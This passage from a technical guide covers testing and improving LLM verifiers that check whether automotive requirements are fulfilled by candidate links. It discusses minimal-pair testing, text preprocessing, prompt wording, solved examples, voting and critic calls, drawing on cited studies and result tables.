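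The models were 12 percentage points better at noticing an increase in a claim's scope than an increase in its certainty. Chen and colleagues count deleting the conditions under which an effect occurred as a change in certainty. Ignoring part of a requirement's trigger condition is a similar mistake, though the study did not test requirements.

A single changed verdict could be due to chance, so the auditor needs minimal pairs from many requirements. Suppose each of 100 requirements (*n*) has two unfulfilled candidates, one with the shared signal and one without it. The verifier accepts both candidates for 7 requirements, only the one with the signal for 20 (*b*), and only the one without it for 2 (*c*). The acceptance rates are again 27% and 9%, a difference of 18 points, but the candidates are now paired by requirement. The margin is 1.96 × √[*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*] / *n*, or 8.5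 points, so the range for the difference narrows to 9.5–26.5 points.

In smaller tests, the auditor can count only the pairs whose verdict changed. If the edit had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, and the probability of six changes all going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%.

Building minimal pairs only from known false acceptances exaggerates the apparent effect of shared words. If the verifier accepts a certain bad candidate in 40% of runs, a second run would reject it 60% of the time without any edit. The auditor can avoid this by choosing pairs without regard to the earlier verdicts. If the pairs do come from known false acceptances, the auditor needs to run both the original and the edited version several more times.

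*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) makes this kind of comparison with newer models. The models had to judge whether an answer cited an internet standard that a later one had replaced. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified 23 of 24 replaced standards from the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents. When the researchers added one line from a deliberately incomplete record that listed the old standard as still in force, Gemini identified only 1. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9 and Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9. No model identified a replacement with the line that it had missed without it. Nothing else in the input changed, so the added line almost certainly caused the declines.

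### Controlling for length, odd wording and topic

If the high-overlap candidates in a test are longer, some of the difference in acceptance may come from their length. Yu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash shorten or expand passages without changing their meaning. The shorter versions consistently scored lower, and expansion raised the scores of low-scoring passages. Unrelated material can also affect performance. In *AutoComply*, Sood and Sprenger (2024) asked older open models whether automotive test scripts covered requirements. Adding unrelated test code to even extremely simple examples considerably reduced performance.

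A limit on length may reverse the problem by making shorter answers more likely to be correct. RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs for testing judges, required the better answer to be no longer than the worse one. Chen and colleagues found that the shorter answer was correct in 59.7% of pairs, so a judge that always chose the shorter one would beat guessing. Swapping one signal name for another of similar length avoids this. When that is impossible, the auditor should check that length alone does not predict the right verdict.

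Edits can also make a text strange. A passage that opens with a remark about word grouping hardly resembles anything a search engine would return, and a verifier might reject it for its strangeness even if shared words easily mislead that verifier in ordinary prose. Signal swaps read naturally but can describe an impossible system, for example one where no unit in the car sends the replacement message. An engineer should therefore review and relabel the edited candidates without knowing which edit produced them.

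Topic is harder to control, because texts about the same thing share words. Shah and colleagues wrote comparison cases for each of 48 replaced standards. The basic case asked which document specified something on a date after the replacement, and its answer wrongly cited the old standard. A date control gave the same answer for an earlier date, when it was still correct. A decoy cited an older standard that a newer one had updated but not replaced, so its answer was also correct. The researchers matched the decoys to the replacements on publication dates, title similarity and, where possible, technical area.

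The date controls would show whether a model objected to every old document, and the decoys would show whether it objected whenever a newer document on the same subject existed. The table gives the results from the two texts alone. Qwen 2.5 32B was tested only in a pilot without decoys.

| Model | Replaced standards identified | Date controls wrongly flagged | Decoys wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
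| GPT-5.5 | 46 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 8 of 48 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 6 of 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 of 48 | 3 of 48 | 9 of 48 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 31 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 6 of 48 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42 of 48 | 43 of 48 | Not tested |

Qwen identified more replaced standards than Claude Opus 4.5 did, but it also flagged nearly all the answers that were correct as of their date. Without those answers as controls, it would have looked like one of the better models.

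The other four models did much more than flag old documents, but they may still have relied on resemblance. Every decoy they flagged had almost the same title as the newer document. Gemma identified 29 of 33 replacements when the titles were nearly identical, but only 2 of 15 otherwise. Some of the flagged decoys were debatable, because the newer document introduced a new version of the protocol that a reader might reasonably prefer.

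Shah and colleagues discovered only after the main runs that they had not controlled for similarity between abstracts. A standard usually repeats much of the abstract of a standard it replaces, but not of one it only updates. Among pairs with nearly identical titles, the median similarity of the abstracts was 0.80 for replacements and 0.17 for decoys. A model that only compared abstracts could therefore have identified most of these replacements and passed most of the decoys without checking whether anything had been replaced. GPT-5.5 flagged 3 of the 7 same-title decoys with similar abstracts, compared with 5 of the other 26, but these numbers are too small to show whether it relied on that similarity. An auditor of trace links can check for such an imbalance before running the verifier by comparing the overlap of the full texts as well as the signal names.

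## Preparing the text before the model reads it

The requirement in the running example names two signals, and the verifier has to determine which one matters. An auditor can do some of that work in advance by editing the text, without changing the model or the question. The edits range from using one name for each signal to deleting part of the requirement. Heavier edits are more likely to change which verdict is correct, so it makes sense to try the lightest first.

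### Consistent terms and clearer wording

The mildest change is to use one name for each thing in both texts and spell out abbreviations. This mainly prevents false rejections caused by different wording. If the project's glossary says that the "brake controller's periodic frame" carries BRAKE_MSG, replacing that phrase with the signal's name makes explicit a match that the verifier could otherwise miss. But if the glossary entry is wrong because the controller sends two periodic frames and only one carries BRAKE_MSG, the replacement can cause a false acceptance in every pair that mentions the other frame.

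In *Detecting Diagnostic Trouble Code Requirement–Implementation Inconsistencies Using LLMs*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) compared automotive requirements with the C code that implements them. Engineers helped them build a table that translated WID23 in a requirement into "Engine temperature threshold exceeded" and LRCF_MOD_STR in the code into LeftRadarConfigModuleStarted. An earlier attempt to match requirements and code without such knowledge had failed. They also found that adding domain knowledge helped far more than switching to newer models, but they published no figures for either.

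Reinpold and colleagues measured the effect of writing style by writing each energy workflow twice, once in a structured, concise style and once in a conversational one. The F1 scores below are for finding unfulfilled requirements.

| Model and style | Unfulfilled requirements found | Reported violations that were real | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, structured | 84% | 91% | 87% |
| GPT-4o, conversational | 87% | 78% | 83% |
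| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, structured | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, conversational | 79% | 70% | 74% |

Structured text helped GPT-4o only by reducing false alarms. For every 100 real violations, it reported about 8 false ones, compared with 25 for conversational text, but it missed slightly more of the real ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised fewer false alarms and missed fewer real violations with structured text. It also recognised 88% of the inapplicable requirements, up from 71%. The two styles differed in more than their terminology, so we can't tell how much consistent names would help on their own.

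Vogelsang, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Requirements Smells in Prompts*, tested how badly written requirements affect a model's ability to judge whether code implements them. They wrote 94 requirements for five small games, including Pong and Snake, and made defective versions of 72 of them. Each defective version had a single flaw, such as a vague pronoun or a contradiction with another requirement. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B judged whether the code implemented each requirement. With clean requirements, both were right about 95% of the time. Accuracy fell by about one percentage point for every ten-point increase in the share of defective requirements. The defects had no statistically significant effect on how well the models found the exact lines of code for each requirement.

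Accuracy varied more by type of defect than the average suggests. On requirements with passive sentences, vague pronouns or negative phrasing, GPT-4o was right 98% of the time and Llama 91%. On ambiguous or contradictory requirements, GPT-4o was right 83% of the time and Llama 86%. Correcting grammar would therefore probably help less than settling what a requirement means, which usually takes someone who knows the project. Human annotators also agreed less often about the defective versions (kappa of 0.74, versus 0.90 for the clean ones), so some of the models' apparent errors may be due to uncertain labels.

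Tidying the text can also remove useful evidence. In *How Requirements Quality Makes (or Breaks) Traceability Link Recovery*, Hey and Frattini (2026) looked for 28 kinds of supposed defect in 189 descriptions of how people use a system, then ran five tools that link such descriptions to code. Some defects made the links less accurate. Implementation details, which guidelines usually advise against including, made the links more accurate, probably because they bring the descriptions' wording closer to the code's.

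### One obligation per requirement

Suppose module M shall set a fault code and switch on a warning lamp if IGN_STATUS is RUN and either BRAKE_MSG or DOOR_MSG stops arriving. A verifier might wrongly accept a candidate that meets only part of this requirement, such as one that sets the fault code only when BRAKE_MSG stops arriving. Splitting the requirement addresses this kind of false acceptance by giving the verifier four obligations to judge separately, one for each combination of message and action.

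Each of the four obligations needs its own copy of the condition. If one of them reads only "module M shall switch on a warning lamp", the lamp must always be on, and a correct candidate will fail. Splitting also causes errors when a requirement allows a choice. It would turn "Store the code locally or send it to the gateway" into two demands, although a candidate needs to meet only one.

More questions also give the verifier more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly rejects 3% of fulfilled obligations and these mistakes are independent, it will reject 1 − 0.97⁴, or about 11.5%, of fulfilled requirements with four obligations.

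Splitting is common when people rewrite requirements in a standard form. *On Converting Natural Language Requirements into Semi-Formal Templates Using LLMs* (Roßkothen, Fuchß et al., 2026) uses a set of 249 requirements that people had converted to MASTeR, a system of sentence patterns similar to EARS. They had split 81 of the 249, producing 410 requirements in all. The researchers had language models do the same conversion and asked five requirements specialists to rate the results from 1 (acceptable as it stands) to 4 (no help). The model Qwen3-235B scored better on average than the human versions for requirements that people had not split (1.79 against 1.93), but worse for those they had split in two (2.20 against 1.65). The study did not test whether a verifier makes fewer mistakes after splitting.

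### Rewriting into a fixed sentence pattern

Patterns such as EARS and MASTeR put the condition in a fixed place and mark it with a keyword, which should make it harder to confuse with the required behaviour. Whoever rewrites the requirement has to decide what kind of condition it contains. MASTeR, for example, has different patterns for a period of time, an event and a logical condition. A wrong choice can turn "as long as the ignition is on" into "as soon as the ignition comes on", and the verifier would then check the wrong behaviour.

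Across all the conversions the specialists rated, Qwen3 did about as well as people. The specialists considered 68% of Qwen3's versions usable with little or no change and 11% no help, compared with 69% and 15% of the human versions. GPT-5, which also checked and revised its own output, did worse, with 59% usable and 22% no help. The specialists did not record their reasons, so the ratings do not show how many of the poor versions had changed the meaning.

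Automatic checks can lead a model to change a requirement's meaning. If a checker flags a missing time limit, a model told to fix the problem might make one up. Roßkothen and colleagues therefore filtered out warnings that the model could resolve only by inventing information.

Translating requirements into formal logic shows which ones are hard to restructure. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), models often succeeded when a requirement divided clearly into a trigger, a response and a period of time. They did worse on permissions and exceptions. One requirement allowed manual override except under two conditions, and the models often got the "if-then" backwards, turning "if the exception holds, there is no override" into "if there is no override, the exception holds."

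A fixed pattern can't supply missing information either. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) describes an aerospace requirement that contains the phrase "as soon as possible". Models tend to translate such phrases as "eventually", which allows any delay, so a verifier that used the translation could accept a system that responded far too late.

### How often a model's rewriting changes the meaning

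Estimates of how often language models change the meaning of text they rewrite vary widely, partly because the texts and instructions differ. Roßkothen and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Okamoto and Kusumoto had language models reorganise whole specifications. The reorganised versions did not retain 20% of the requirements that the researchers checked by hand. In *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions* (2026), people reviewed a model's revisions of their own requirements. Only a few reported a loss of meaning, although one said the revision had missed the core of the requirement. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), annotators agreed that rewriting rarely changed the meaning of scientific claims, but disagreed about which claims it had changed.

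*Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) reports many more possible changes of meaning. Kaliutau told Gemma 4 31B to reword all but one sentence of a passage while keeping every fact and qualification. A review of 24 of these rewrites found a possible change of meaning in 20. Rewording a whole passage creates more opportunities for error than converting one requirement, so the rate for requirements may be much lower.

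A second model may not catch the changes. Kaliutau planted one change in each of 80 passages, such as replacing "roughly 1.5 percent" with "exactly 1.5 percent". Four models then judged whether two versions of each altered passage still meant the same as the original. One version was otherwise untouched and the other had been reworded by Gemma, but the altered sentence was identical in both. The models also judged the reworded versions using a checklist of points to examine, including qualifications, negation, frequency and scope. The table shows how often they wrongly approved the altered passages.

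| Model | Only the planted change | Rest of the passage reworded | Reworded, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

The many harmless differences in the reworded passages may have made the harmful one look minor, even though these passages probably contained further changes of meaning that should have given the models more reason to reject them. DeepSeek approved one passage while noting in its explanation that "often" had become "always". The checklist worked well on these passages, but the study included no fully reworded passages that kept their meaning, so it can't show how many good conversions the checklist would reject.

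### Separate fields for the condition, target and action

Copying a requirement's condition, target content and action into labelled fields avoids some of these risks. If a model does the copying, ordinary software can check that every field appears word for word in the original, which would catch the model adding a time limit or changing "roughly" to "exactly". The model can still put a phrase in the wrong field. If it entered IGN_STATUS as the target, even a verifier that followed its instructions perfectly would accept the bad candidate.

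Fields are useful even before the verifier sees a pair. When Niu and colleagues searched for missing trace links, one of their filters kept only pairs that shared a message name anywhere in the text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 502 of the 1,919 pairs that remained, and 73 of these were wrong. In all 73, the shared message came from the trigger condition. The same filter would keep the running example, but a filter that ran after field extraction would drop it:

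| Part of the requirement compared | Names in the requirement | Names in the candidate | Shared names | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text | IGN_STATUS, BRAKE_MSG | IGN_STATUS, DOOR_MSG | IGN_STATUS | Goes to the verifier |
| Target content only | BRAKE_MSG | IGN_STATUS, DOOR_MSG | None | Dropped |

With perfect field extraction, this change of order should have removed nearly all 73 errors, because a candidate that covered the target message would have been a correct link. But it could lose true links, because message names often differ slightly between requirements, as Niu and colleagues note. If the candidate calls the message BRK_MSG, the whole-text filter keeps the pair because both texts mention IGN_STATUS, but the target-only filter drops it. The names must therefore be consistent before the filter runs, and someone should read a sample of the dropped pairs.

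The candidate should also be split into fields. "While BRAKE_MSG is arriving, report lost communication if DOOR_MSG is missing" contains the target name, BRAKE_MSG, only in its condition. The filter should compare the requirement's target with the messages whose absence the candidate reports.

Each requirement in that study followed one of four sentence patterns, one of which was fairly loose. Simple rules might extract most of the fields without a language model. Less regular documents would probably need a model and more checking.

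To compare code with requirements, Zhang and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet turn each of 89 C functions into five fields: the function's name, the fault code's number, the enabling condition, and the actions to take when the fault is present and when it is absent. The model then scored each field's similarity to the requirement from 0 to 1, and the researchers averaged the scores. Experts found real inconsistencies in all 3 functions that averaged below 0.6, in 14 of the 31 that averaged between 0.6 and 0.75, and in none of the 55 that averaged higher. The paper reports a precision of over 75% for the middle group, but 14 of 31 is 45%.

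An average can hide a serious mismatch in one field. If the enabling condition scores 0.2 and the other four fields score 1, the average is 0.84, well inside the range the researchers treated as consistent. None of the 55 high-scoring functions had such a mismatch, but an auditor can avoid the risk by checking each field's score. The researchers did not run the same comparison without fields, so their results can't show how much the fields helped.

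Turning code into full sentences gives a model more freedom than filling in fields. Korn, Bartel and colleagues (2026), in *On the Viability of Requirements Generation From Code*, had GPT-5.4 mini write requirements from two code bases. Of the requirements meant to be free of defects, 24.5% had at least one, such as an ambiguity or a vague term. The human evaluators often disagreed about what counted as a defect, so the rate is uncertain. Even so, a verifier that compared these sentences with the original requirements would have to handle ambiguities that the code did not contain.

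### Removing the trigger condition

Once the fields exist, an auditor can leave out the trigger condition and ask the verifier only about the target content. The shortened requirement doesn't mention IGN_STATUS, so that name can no longer lead the verifier to accept the running example. Removing the condition and action might also reduce false rejections. Niu and colleagues read the errors their best system made on existing links and found that the model made most of its false rejections because the candidate didn't cover other parts of the requirement, such as the trigger condition or the action.

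They propose excluding the trigger condition in future searches for missing links, and identifying the parts of each requirement before checking existing links. They do not report testing either idea, and there seems to be no later published test of trigger removal in a language-model verifier. The closest evidence comes from an older tool that matches requirements to code by the similarity of their words' meanings. According to Niu and colleagues, the tool became more accurate when a classifier first removed irrelevant parts of the requirements. It did not have to judge whether the code fulfilled a requirement, so the result may not apply to language-model verifiers.

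Removing the condition can hide a real mismatch. The four candidates below are invented. The requirement is still to set a fault code if BRAKE_MSG stops arriving while IGN_STATUS is RUN.

| Candidate | Does it cover the target? | Does its condition match? |
|---|---|---|
| Report lost communication if IGN_STATUS or DOOR_MSG is missing | No | No need to check |
| While IGN_STATUS is RUN, report lost communication if BRAKE_MSG is missing | Yes | Yes |
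| While IGN_STATUS is ACCESSORY, report lost communication if BRAKE_MSG is missing | Yes | No |
| Report lost communication if BRAKE_MSG is missing | Yes | It has no condition |

A verifier given only the target content would accept the last three. The third checks for the fault only when the ignition is in its accessory position, so the module would not report a message lost while the car was running. Under Niu and colleagues' criterion, this is still a valid trace link because the candidate covers the right message. But the candidate does not fulfil the requirement, and an auditor testing for fulfilment has to check the condition separately.

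The fourth candidate reports the fault in every ignition state, including RUN. That is acceptable unless "if" also means "only if". Practitioners surveyed by Fischbach and colleagues were split almost equally on whether it does.

Some conditions are too important to remove. Without "on the ground" and "in flight", for example, the two thrust reverser requirements contradict each other.

Extraction errors could easily cancel out the benefit. Suppose removing the trigger prevents 30 of the 60 false acceptances made by the hypothetical verifier from the first section. If each extraction error causes a false rejection, errors on 3.4% of the 880 valid links it had accepted would create 30 new mistakes. One bad extraction can also affect several links, since the 2,132 links that Niu and colleagues checked came from only 1,320 stakeholder requirements. Checking the fields once for each requirement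 is therefore more efficient than checking them once for each link.

### Replacing names with neutral placeholders

The most intrusive change replaces the signal names with placeholders. If IGN_STATUS, BRAKE_MSG and DOOR_MSG become SIGNAL_1, SIGNAL_2 and SIGNAL_3 in both texts, the requirement and the bad candidate still share SIGNAL_1, so the overlap remains. Placeholders help prevent a different error, in which a verifier infers from the name check_brakes that a function must check the brakes.

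An auditor who also wanted to remove the shared term would have to give IGN_STATUS a different placeholder in each text. The verifier could then not compare the two conditions, because nothing would show that they refer to the same signal. Deleting the condition has the same effect on the target check without misrepresenting the system.

Placeholders also remove information the verifier may need. For example, the verifier could no longer connect SIGNAL_2 with the "brake controller's periodic frame", so a change meant to prevent false acceptances could cause more false rejections.

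In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) replaced names in programs with placeholders such as func0 and var0, or with misleading names taken from unrelated programs, without changing what the programs did. One of the tasks was to decide whether a description matched a piece of code. The models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 70B, generally did worse when the names were misleading or less informative. Changes to the prompt and further training did not remove the problem.

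Moon and colleagues, by contrast, found that random variable names barely affected GPT-4o's verdicts on correct programs. The difference may depend on how much other evidence the text contains. Shen and colleagues found smaller effects when a model could work out the answer from the surrounding code. A one-sentence requirement contains little such evidence, so replacing its signal names is probably riskier than renaming variables in a complete program.

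Placeholders can keep some of the lost information if they show what kind of thing each name refers to, as labels such as class1, method1 and var1 do in *When Names Disappear* (2025). For automotive requirements, STATE_1 and MSG_1 would preserve the difference between an ignition state and a message. They would not show which one is the target, because in the bad candidate IGN_STATUS is itself a message to watch for.

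## Wording the question and choosing the examples

An auditor can also leave both texts as they are and change the prompt. A new prompt can make a verifier more accurate or only change how often it outputs "yes", so the auditor needs to compare the rates of both false acceptances and false rejections.

### Saying what counts as a match

*TraceLLM* improved a prompt for GPT-4o mini one step at a time, using CM1, a NASA data set with 22 high-level requirements for a scientific instrument and 53 descriptions of its design elements. When the prompt asked only whether two texts were linked, the model judged most pairs to be linked. Later versions named the two kinds of text and asked whether the design element fulfills the requirement. "Fulfill" worked better than "implement" or "satisfy".

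In one of the remaining mistakes, the requirement and the design element both mentioned a ring buffer, a block of memory that a program reuses in a loop. The requirement called for a component to fill a ring buffer with data for other tasks, while the design element explained how to tell whether a ring buffer is full or empty. GPT-4o mini accepted the pair because a ring buffer is a way to store data for retrieval. The researchers then asked the model whether the design element "directly" fulfils the requirement. On their validation set, the data they used to compare prompts, precision rose from 0.38 to 0.49 and recall stayed at 0.56.

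The validation set held a fifth of the data, about 9 true links and 224 unlinked pairs. A recall of 0.56 means the model found 5 of the 9 true links. At those precisions, it also accepted about 8 unlinked pairs with the old wording and 5 with the new one. The word "directly" therefore prevented about three false acceptances. This is encouraging, but the improvement could easily be specific to those pairs.

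The word "directly" does not suit every model. When the researchers tuned the prompt separately for eight models, the best prompts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and both sizes of Llama 3.1 did not include it. Llama 3.1 8B found 6% of the true links with GPT-4o mini's final prompt and 39% with its own. The researchers attribute the gap to "directly", but only GPT-4o mini's prompt included the fact that the texts came from an aerospace system, so the comparison does not isolate the word's effect.

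They also told GPT-4o mini to reason about the link before answering, and recall fell from 0.69 to 0.56. This is poor evidence against reasoning, because they limited every answer to a single token, which is enough for "Yes" or "No" but left the model no room to write any reasoning.

### Adding solved examples

A more precise instruction may not stop a verifier from accepting invalid links. When Niu and colleagues told Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check only the message or signal in the requirement, it still accepted more than half of the invalid automotive links. Solved examples helped much more. The error counts below are calculated from the published percentages for 2,132 links.

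| Prompt for Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Macro-F1 | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 58.75% | 113 | 323 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 63.7% | 19 | 486 |
| 16 fixed examples | 92.75% | 25 | 29 |
| 16 fixed examples, majority of ten answers | 92.92% | 31 | 20 |
| Three valid and three invalid examples, chosen for each link | 96.72% | 14 | 10 |

The 16 fixed examples covered every combination of four sentence patterns, two actions (setting or clearing a fault code) and two verdicts. For the last row, the researchers used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They compared the link under test with all the other labelled links and put the three most similar valid ones and the three most similar invalid ones in the prompt. The prompt with these six examples led to less than half as many mistakes as the one with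 the 16 fixed examples.

Similar invalid examples probably help because they show that a shared term is not enough. Suppose the verifier has to judge the running example, in which the requirement is about BRAKE_MSG and the candidate watches for IGN_STATUS or DOOR_MSG. Its prompt might include these two invented examples:

| Requirement | Candidate reports lost communication if | Answer |
|---|---|---|
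| While IGN_STATUS is RUN, set the fault code if HORN_MSG is missing | IGN_STATUS or HORN_MSG is missing | Yes |
| While IGN_STATUS is RUN, set the fault code if LAMP_MSG is missing | IGN_STATUS or HORN_MSG is missing | No |

The target message can explain why the answers differ, but IGN_STATUS can't, because it appears in both pairs. An invalid example about an unrelated part of the car would be less useful, because a verifier that relied on shared words would already reject it. Niu and colleagues did not compare similar invalid examples with dissimilar ones, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

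Their test may also have made retrieval look better than it would be for a team starting on a different system. The 2,132 links involve only 48 system requirements, about 44 each. When the researchers tested one link, all the others were available as examples, and the most similar ones probably often had the same candidate. A team checking a new version of a familiar system would also have this advantage.

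The researchers made the test harder by taking examples only from the three sentence patterns that the tested requirement did not follow. Macro-F1 fell to 90.86%, below the score for the fixed examples, which covered all four patterns. The verifier did worst on requirements about missing messages, where it caught only 67.65% of the invalid links, since the other three patterns all deal with implausible data. An auditor should therefore include at least one valid and one invalid example of each pattern, even if more similar examples are available.

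Similar examples are not always best when searching for missing links. *TraceLLM* gave GPT-4o mini two examples at a time, one linked pair and one unlinked pair, and varied how it chose them.

| Examples in the prompt | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Two random ones | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Two similar to the tested pair | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Two that differ from each other | 0.40 | 0.82 |

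The researchers prefer the last method because they consider recall more important. It finds more true links than the other methods, but six in ten of its proposed links are false. With six examples, the difference between the last two methods nearly disappeared. Two random examples gave a lower F2 score than no examples on all four data sets, so an auditor cannot assume that any example is better than none. Using equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs improved every method the researchers used.

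Some models respond badly to examples. With the 16 fixed examples from the automotive study, Mistral 7B accepted almost every link, and the share of invalid links it caught fell from 54% to 3%. Claude 2 instead began rejecting valid links, and the share it accepted fell from 99.9% to 36%.

### Why voting hardly helps

Asking the same question ten times and taking the most common answer reduced Claude 3.5 Sonnet's mistakes from 54 to 51. False rejections fell by nine, but false acceptances rose by six, so voting did not help with the shared-term shortcut.

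Peng and colleagues found with gpt-oss-120b that voting can't correct a mistake that a model makes nearly every time. Voting helps only with pairs that the model usually gets right. If each answer has a 60% chance of being right and the answers are independent, a majority of nine is right 73% of the time. But if a model consistently mistakes IGN_STATUS for the target content, all the votes will be wrong in the same way.

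Niu and colleagues also set the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary, to zero, so the ten answers for most links would have been nearly identical. A higher temperature would be a fairer test of voting.

### Describing the texts before judging them

Jin and Chen designed two prompts to stop models from finding fault with correct programs. The first has the model list everything the code must do to meet the requirement, mark each item as satisfied or not, and then give a verdict. The second has it describe what the code should do and what it actually does, then compare the two point by point. The table shows the share of supposedly correct programs that each model accepted.

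| Model and programs | Verdict only | Obligations first | Behaviours compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, HumanEval | 52.4% | 72.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-4o, MBPP | 63.7% | 48.3% | 68.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, HumanEval | 59.1% | 67.7% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, MBPP | 66.5% | 69.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, HumanEval | 78.0% | 82.9% | 78.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, MBPP | 56.9% | 66.1% | 62.7% |

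Listing obligations may have hurt GPT-4o on MBPP because the tasks are usually only a sentence long. The prompt asks for edge cases and constraints as well as the main function, so a model given such a short task may invent some and then reject the code for not meeting them. Some of the extra rejections may have been right, since Farrag later found that many of the MBPP programs labelled correct were faulty.

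None of the programs was meant to be faulty, so these gains may just come from leniency. Comparing behaviours still seems worth trying against the shared-term shortcut. In the running example, a model describing the candidate has to write that the candidate reports a missing IGN_STATUS or DOOR_MSG, which makes the absence of BRAKE_MSG easy to see. An auditor would need to test the comparison on invalid candidates before relying on it.

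### How many requirements to check at once

Putting several requirements in one prompt saves money, because the model reads the candidate only once. Reinpold and colleagues tried lists of 5, 10 and 20 requirements in their energy workflows. These are the results for finding unfulfilled requirements, averaged over their three prompts.

| Model and list length | Unfulfilled requirements found | Reported violations that were real | F1 |
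|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5 | 94% | 94% | 0.94 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10 | 77% | 79% | 0.78 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 20 | 77% | 64% | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o, 5 | 91% | 93% | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o, 10 | 85% | 81% | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o, 20 | 82% | 79% | 0.81 |

Part of this decline could have happened even if the models judged each requirement as accurately in long lists as in short ones. Each specification violated at most four requirements, however long the list was, so longer lists contained more fulfilled requirements that a model could wrongly report as violated. Suppose a model finds 80% of violations and wrongly reports 5% of fulfilled requirements. In a list of 5 with two violations, two fulfilled requirements and one that does not apply, about 94% of its reports would be correct. In a list of 20 with two violations and 14 fulfilled requirements, only about 70% would be.

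That effect cannot explain why the models found a smaller share of the violations in longer lists. Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 6% of them in the shortest lists and 23% in the longer ones. The models' ability to recognise inapplicable requirements changed much less. Short lists were clearly safer for these older models, and a team with a newer model can easily check whether list length matters by running the same requirements one at a time and in batches.

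Splitting up the candidate is riskier, because a requirement may depend on several parts of it. Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches*, gave GPT-5 one requirement and all of a project's code files at once. An older method showed the model one file at a time, chosen from the 20 files most similar to the requirement. With the same model and prompt, giving it every file raised average recall from 42.3% to 50.4% and left precision almost unchanged. Some of the gain came from files that the older method never showed the model, so the study does not measure the benefit of seeing the files together.

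### Using a second model call to look for false links

Banerjee and colleagues also tested whether a critic could remove false links. They first told GPT-5 to find as many links as possible and to prefer a false link over a missed one. A second call, with GPT-5 as critic, listed the links that the code did not seem to support. A third call read the criticism and decided which links to keep. In another set-up, one call argued for links, another argued against them, and a third acted as judge. The table gives the combined results for three software projects with 987 true links.

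| Set-up | True links found | False links reported |
|---|---|---|
| One call, cautious prompt | 473 | 700 |
| One call, prompt that favours finding links | 788 | 3,971 |
| The same prompt, followed by a critic | 640 | 2,015 |
| Debate, cautious prompt | 571 | 1,170 |
| Debate, prompt that favours finding links | 682 | 2,380 |

The critic set-up produced about half as many false links as the single call with the same prompt, but also 19% fewer true ones. Average precision rose from 17.8% to 26.9%, and average recall fell from 80.9% to 66.5%. The critic did better than deleting links at random, which would have removed the same share of true and false links.

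Changing the prompt had an even larger effect than adding the critic. The prompt that favours finding links differs from the cautious one by a single instruction, but it returned 315 more true links and 3,271 more false ones. An auditor should therefore try a stricter first question before adding extra calls. The critic did remove about 13 false links for each true one lost, slightly better than the cautious prompt's ratio of about 10 to one.

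The critic and the first call used the same model, so they may have misread some files in the same way. A critic from another company might catch more, but the study did not test one. The study searched for missing links between requirements and code, and a critic may perform differently on links that engineers have already made.

### Comparing the verdict with a similarity score

A similarity score is a poor verifier by itself, but it may help identify verdicts that need checking. Niu and colleagues compared the 24 mistakes of their best verifier with the 292 made by a sentence-similarity model and found no link that both got wrong. They suggest combining the two methods but did not test this.

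If this finding held elsewhere, the two methods would be right about every link on which they agreed. A person could then review the 316 links on which they disagreed, about 15% of all links, and correct all 24 of the verifier's mistakes. Without that review, the combination would do worse than the verifier alone. Accepting a link only if both methods accepted it would remove the 14 false acceptances but result in about 127 false rejections.

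The complete lack of overlap between the two methods' misses is suspicious. The similarity model caught only 20% of all invalid links, yet it must have caught all 14 that the verifier missed. If its successes were unrelated to the verifier's mistakes, the chance of that would be about one in six billion. The published percentages also fit 204 invalid links for the verifier but 219 for the similarity model, so the two evaluations may have used slightly different labels. Auditors should measure the overlap on their own data before relying on agreement between the methods.

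### Deciding whether to keep a change

An auditor can use the following procedure for a new wording, a new set of examples or an additional model call.

1. Before writing prompts, divide the labelled pairs into a development set and a held-out set. Keep all pairs with the same requirement in one set and, where possible, do the same for candidates.
2. Decide how many extra false rejections would be acceptable to prevent one false acceptance.
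3. Make one change at a time and choose between versions on the development set.
4. Run the old and new versions on the held-out set and count both kinds of mistake.
5. Sort the mistakes by cause again, using the same definitions as before.
6. Keep the change only if the trade is acceptable and the mistakes it was meant to prevent have become rarer.
7. Record the model, prompt and examples, and repeat the test when any of them changes.

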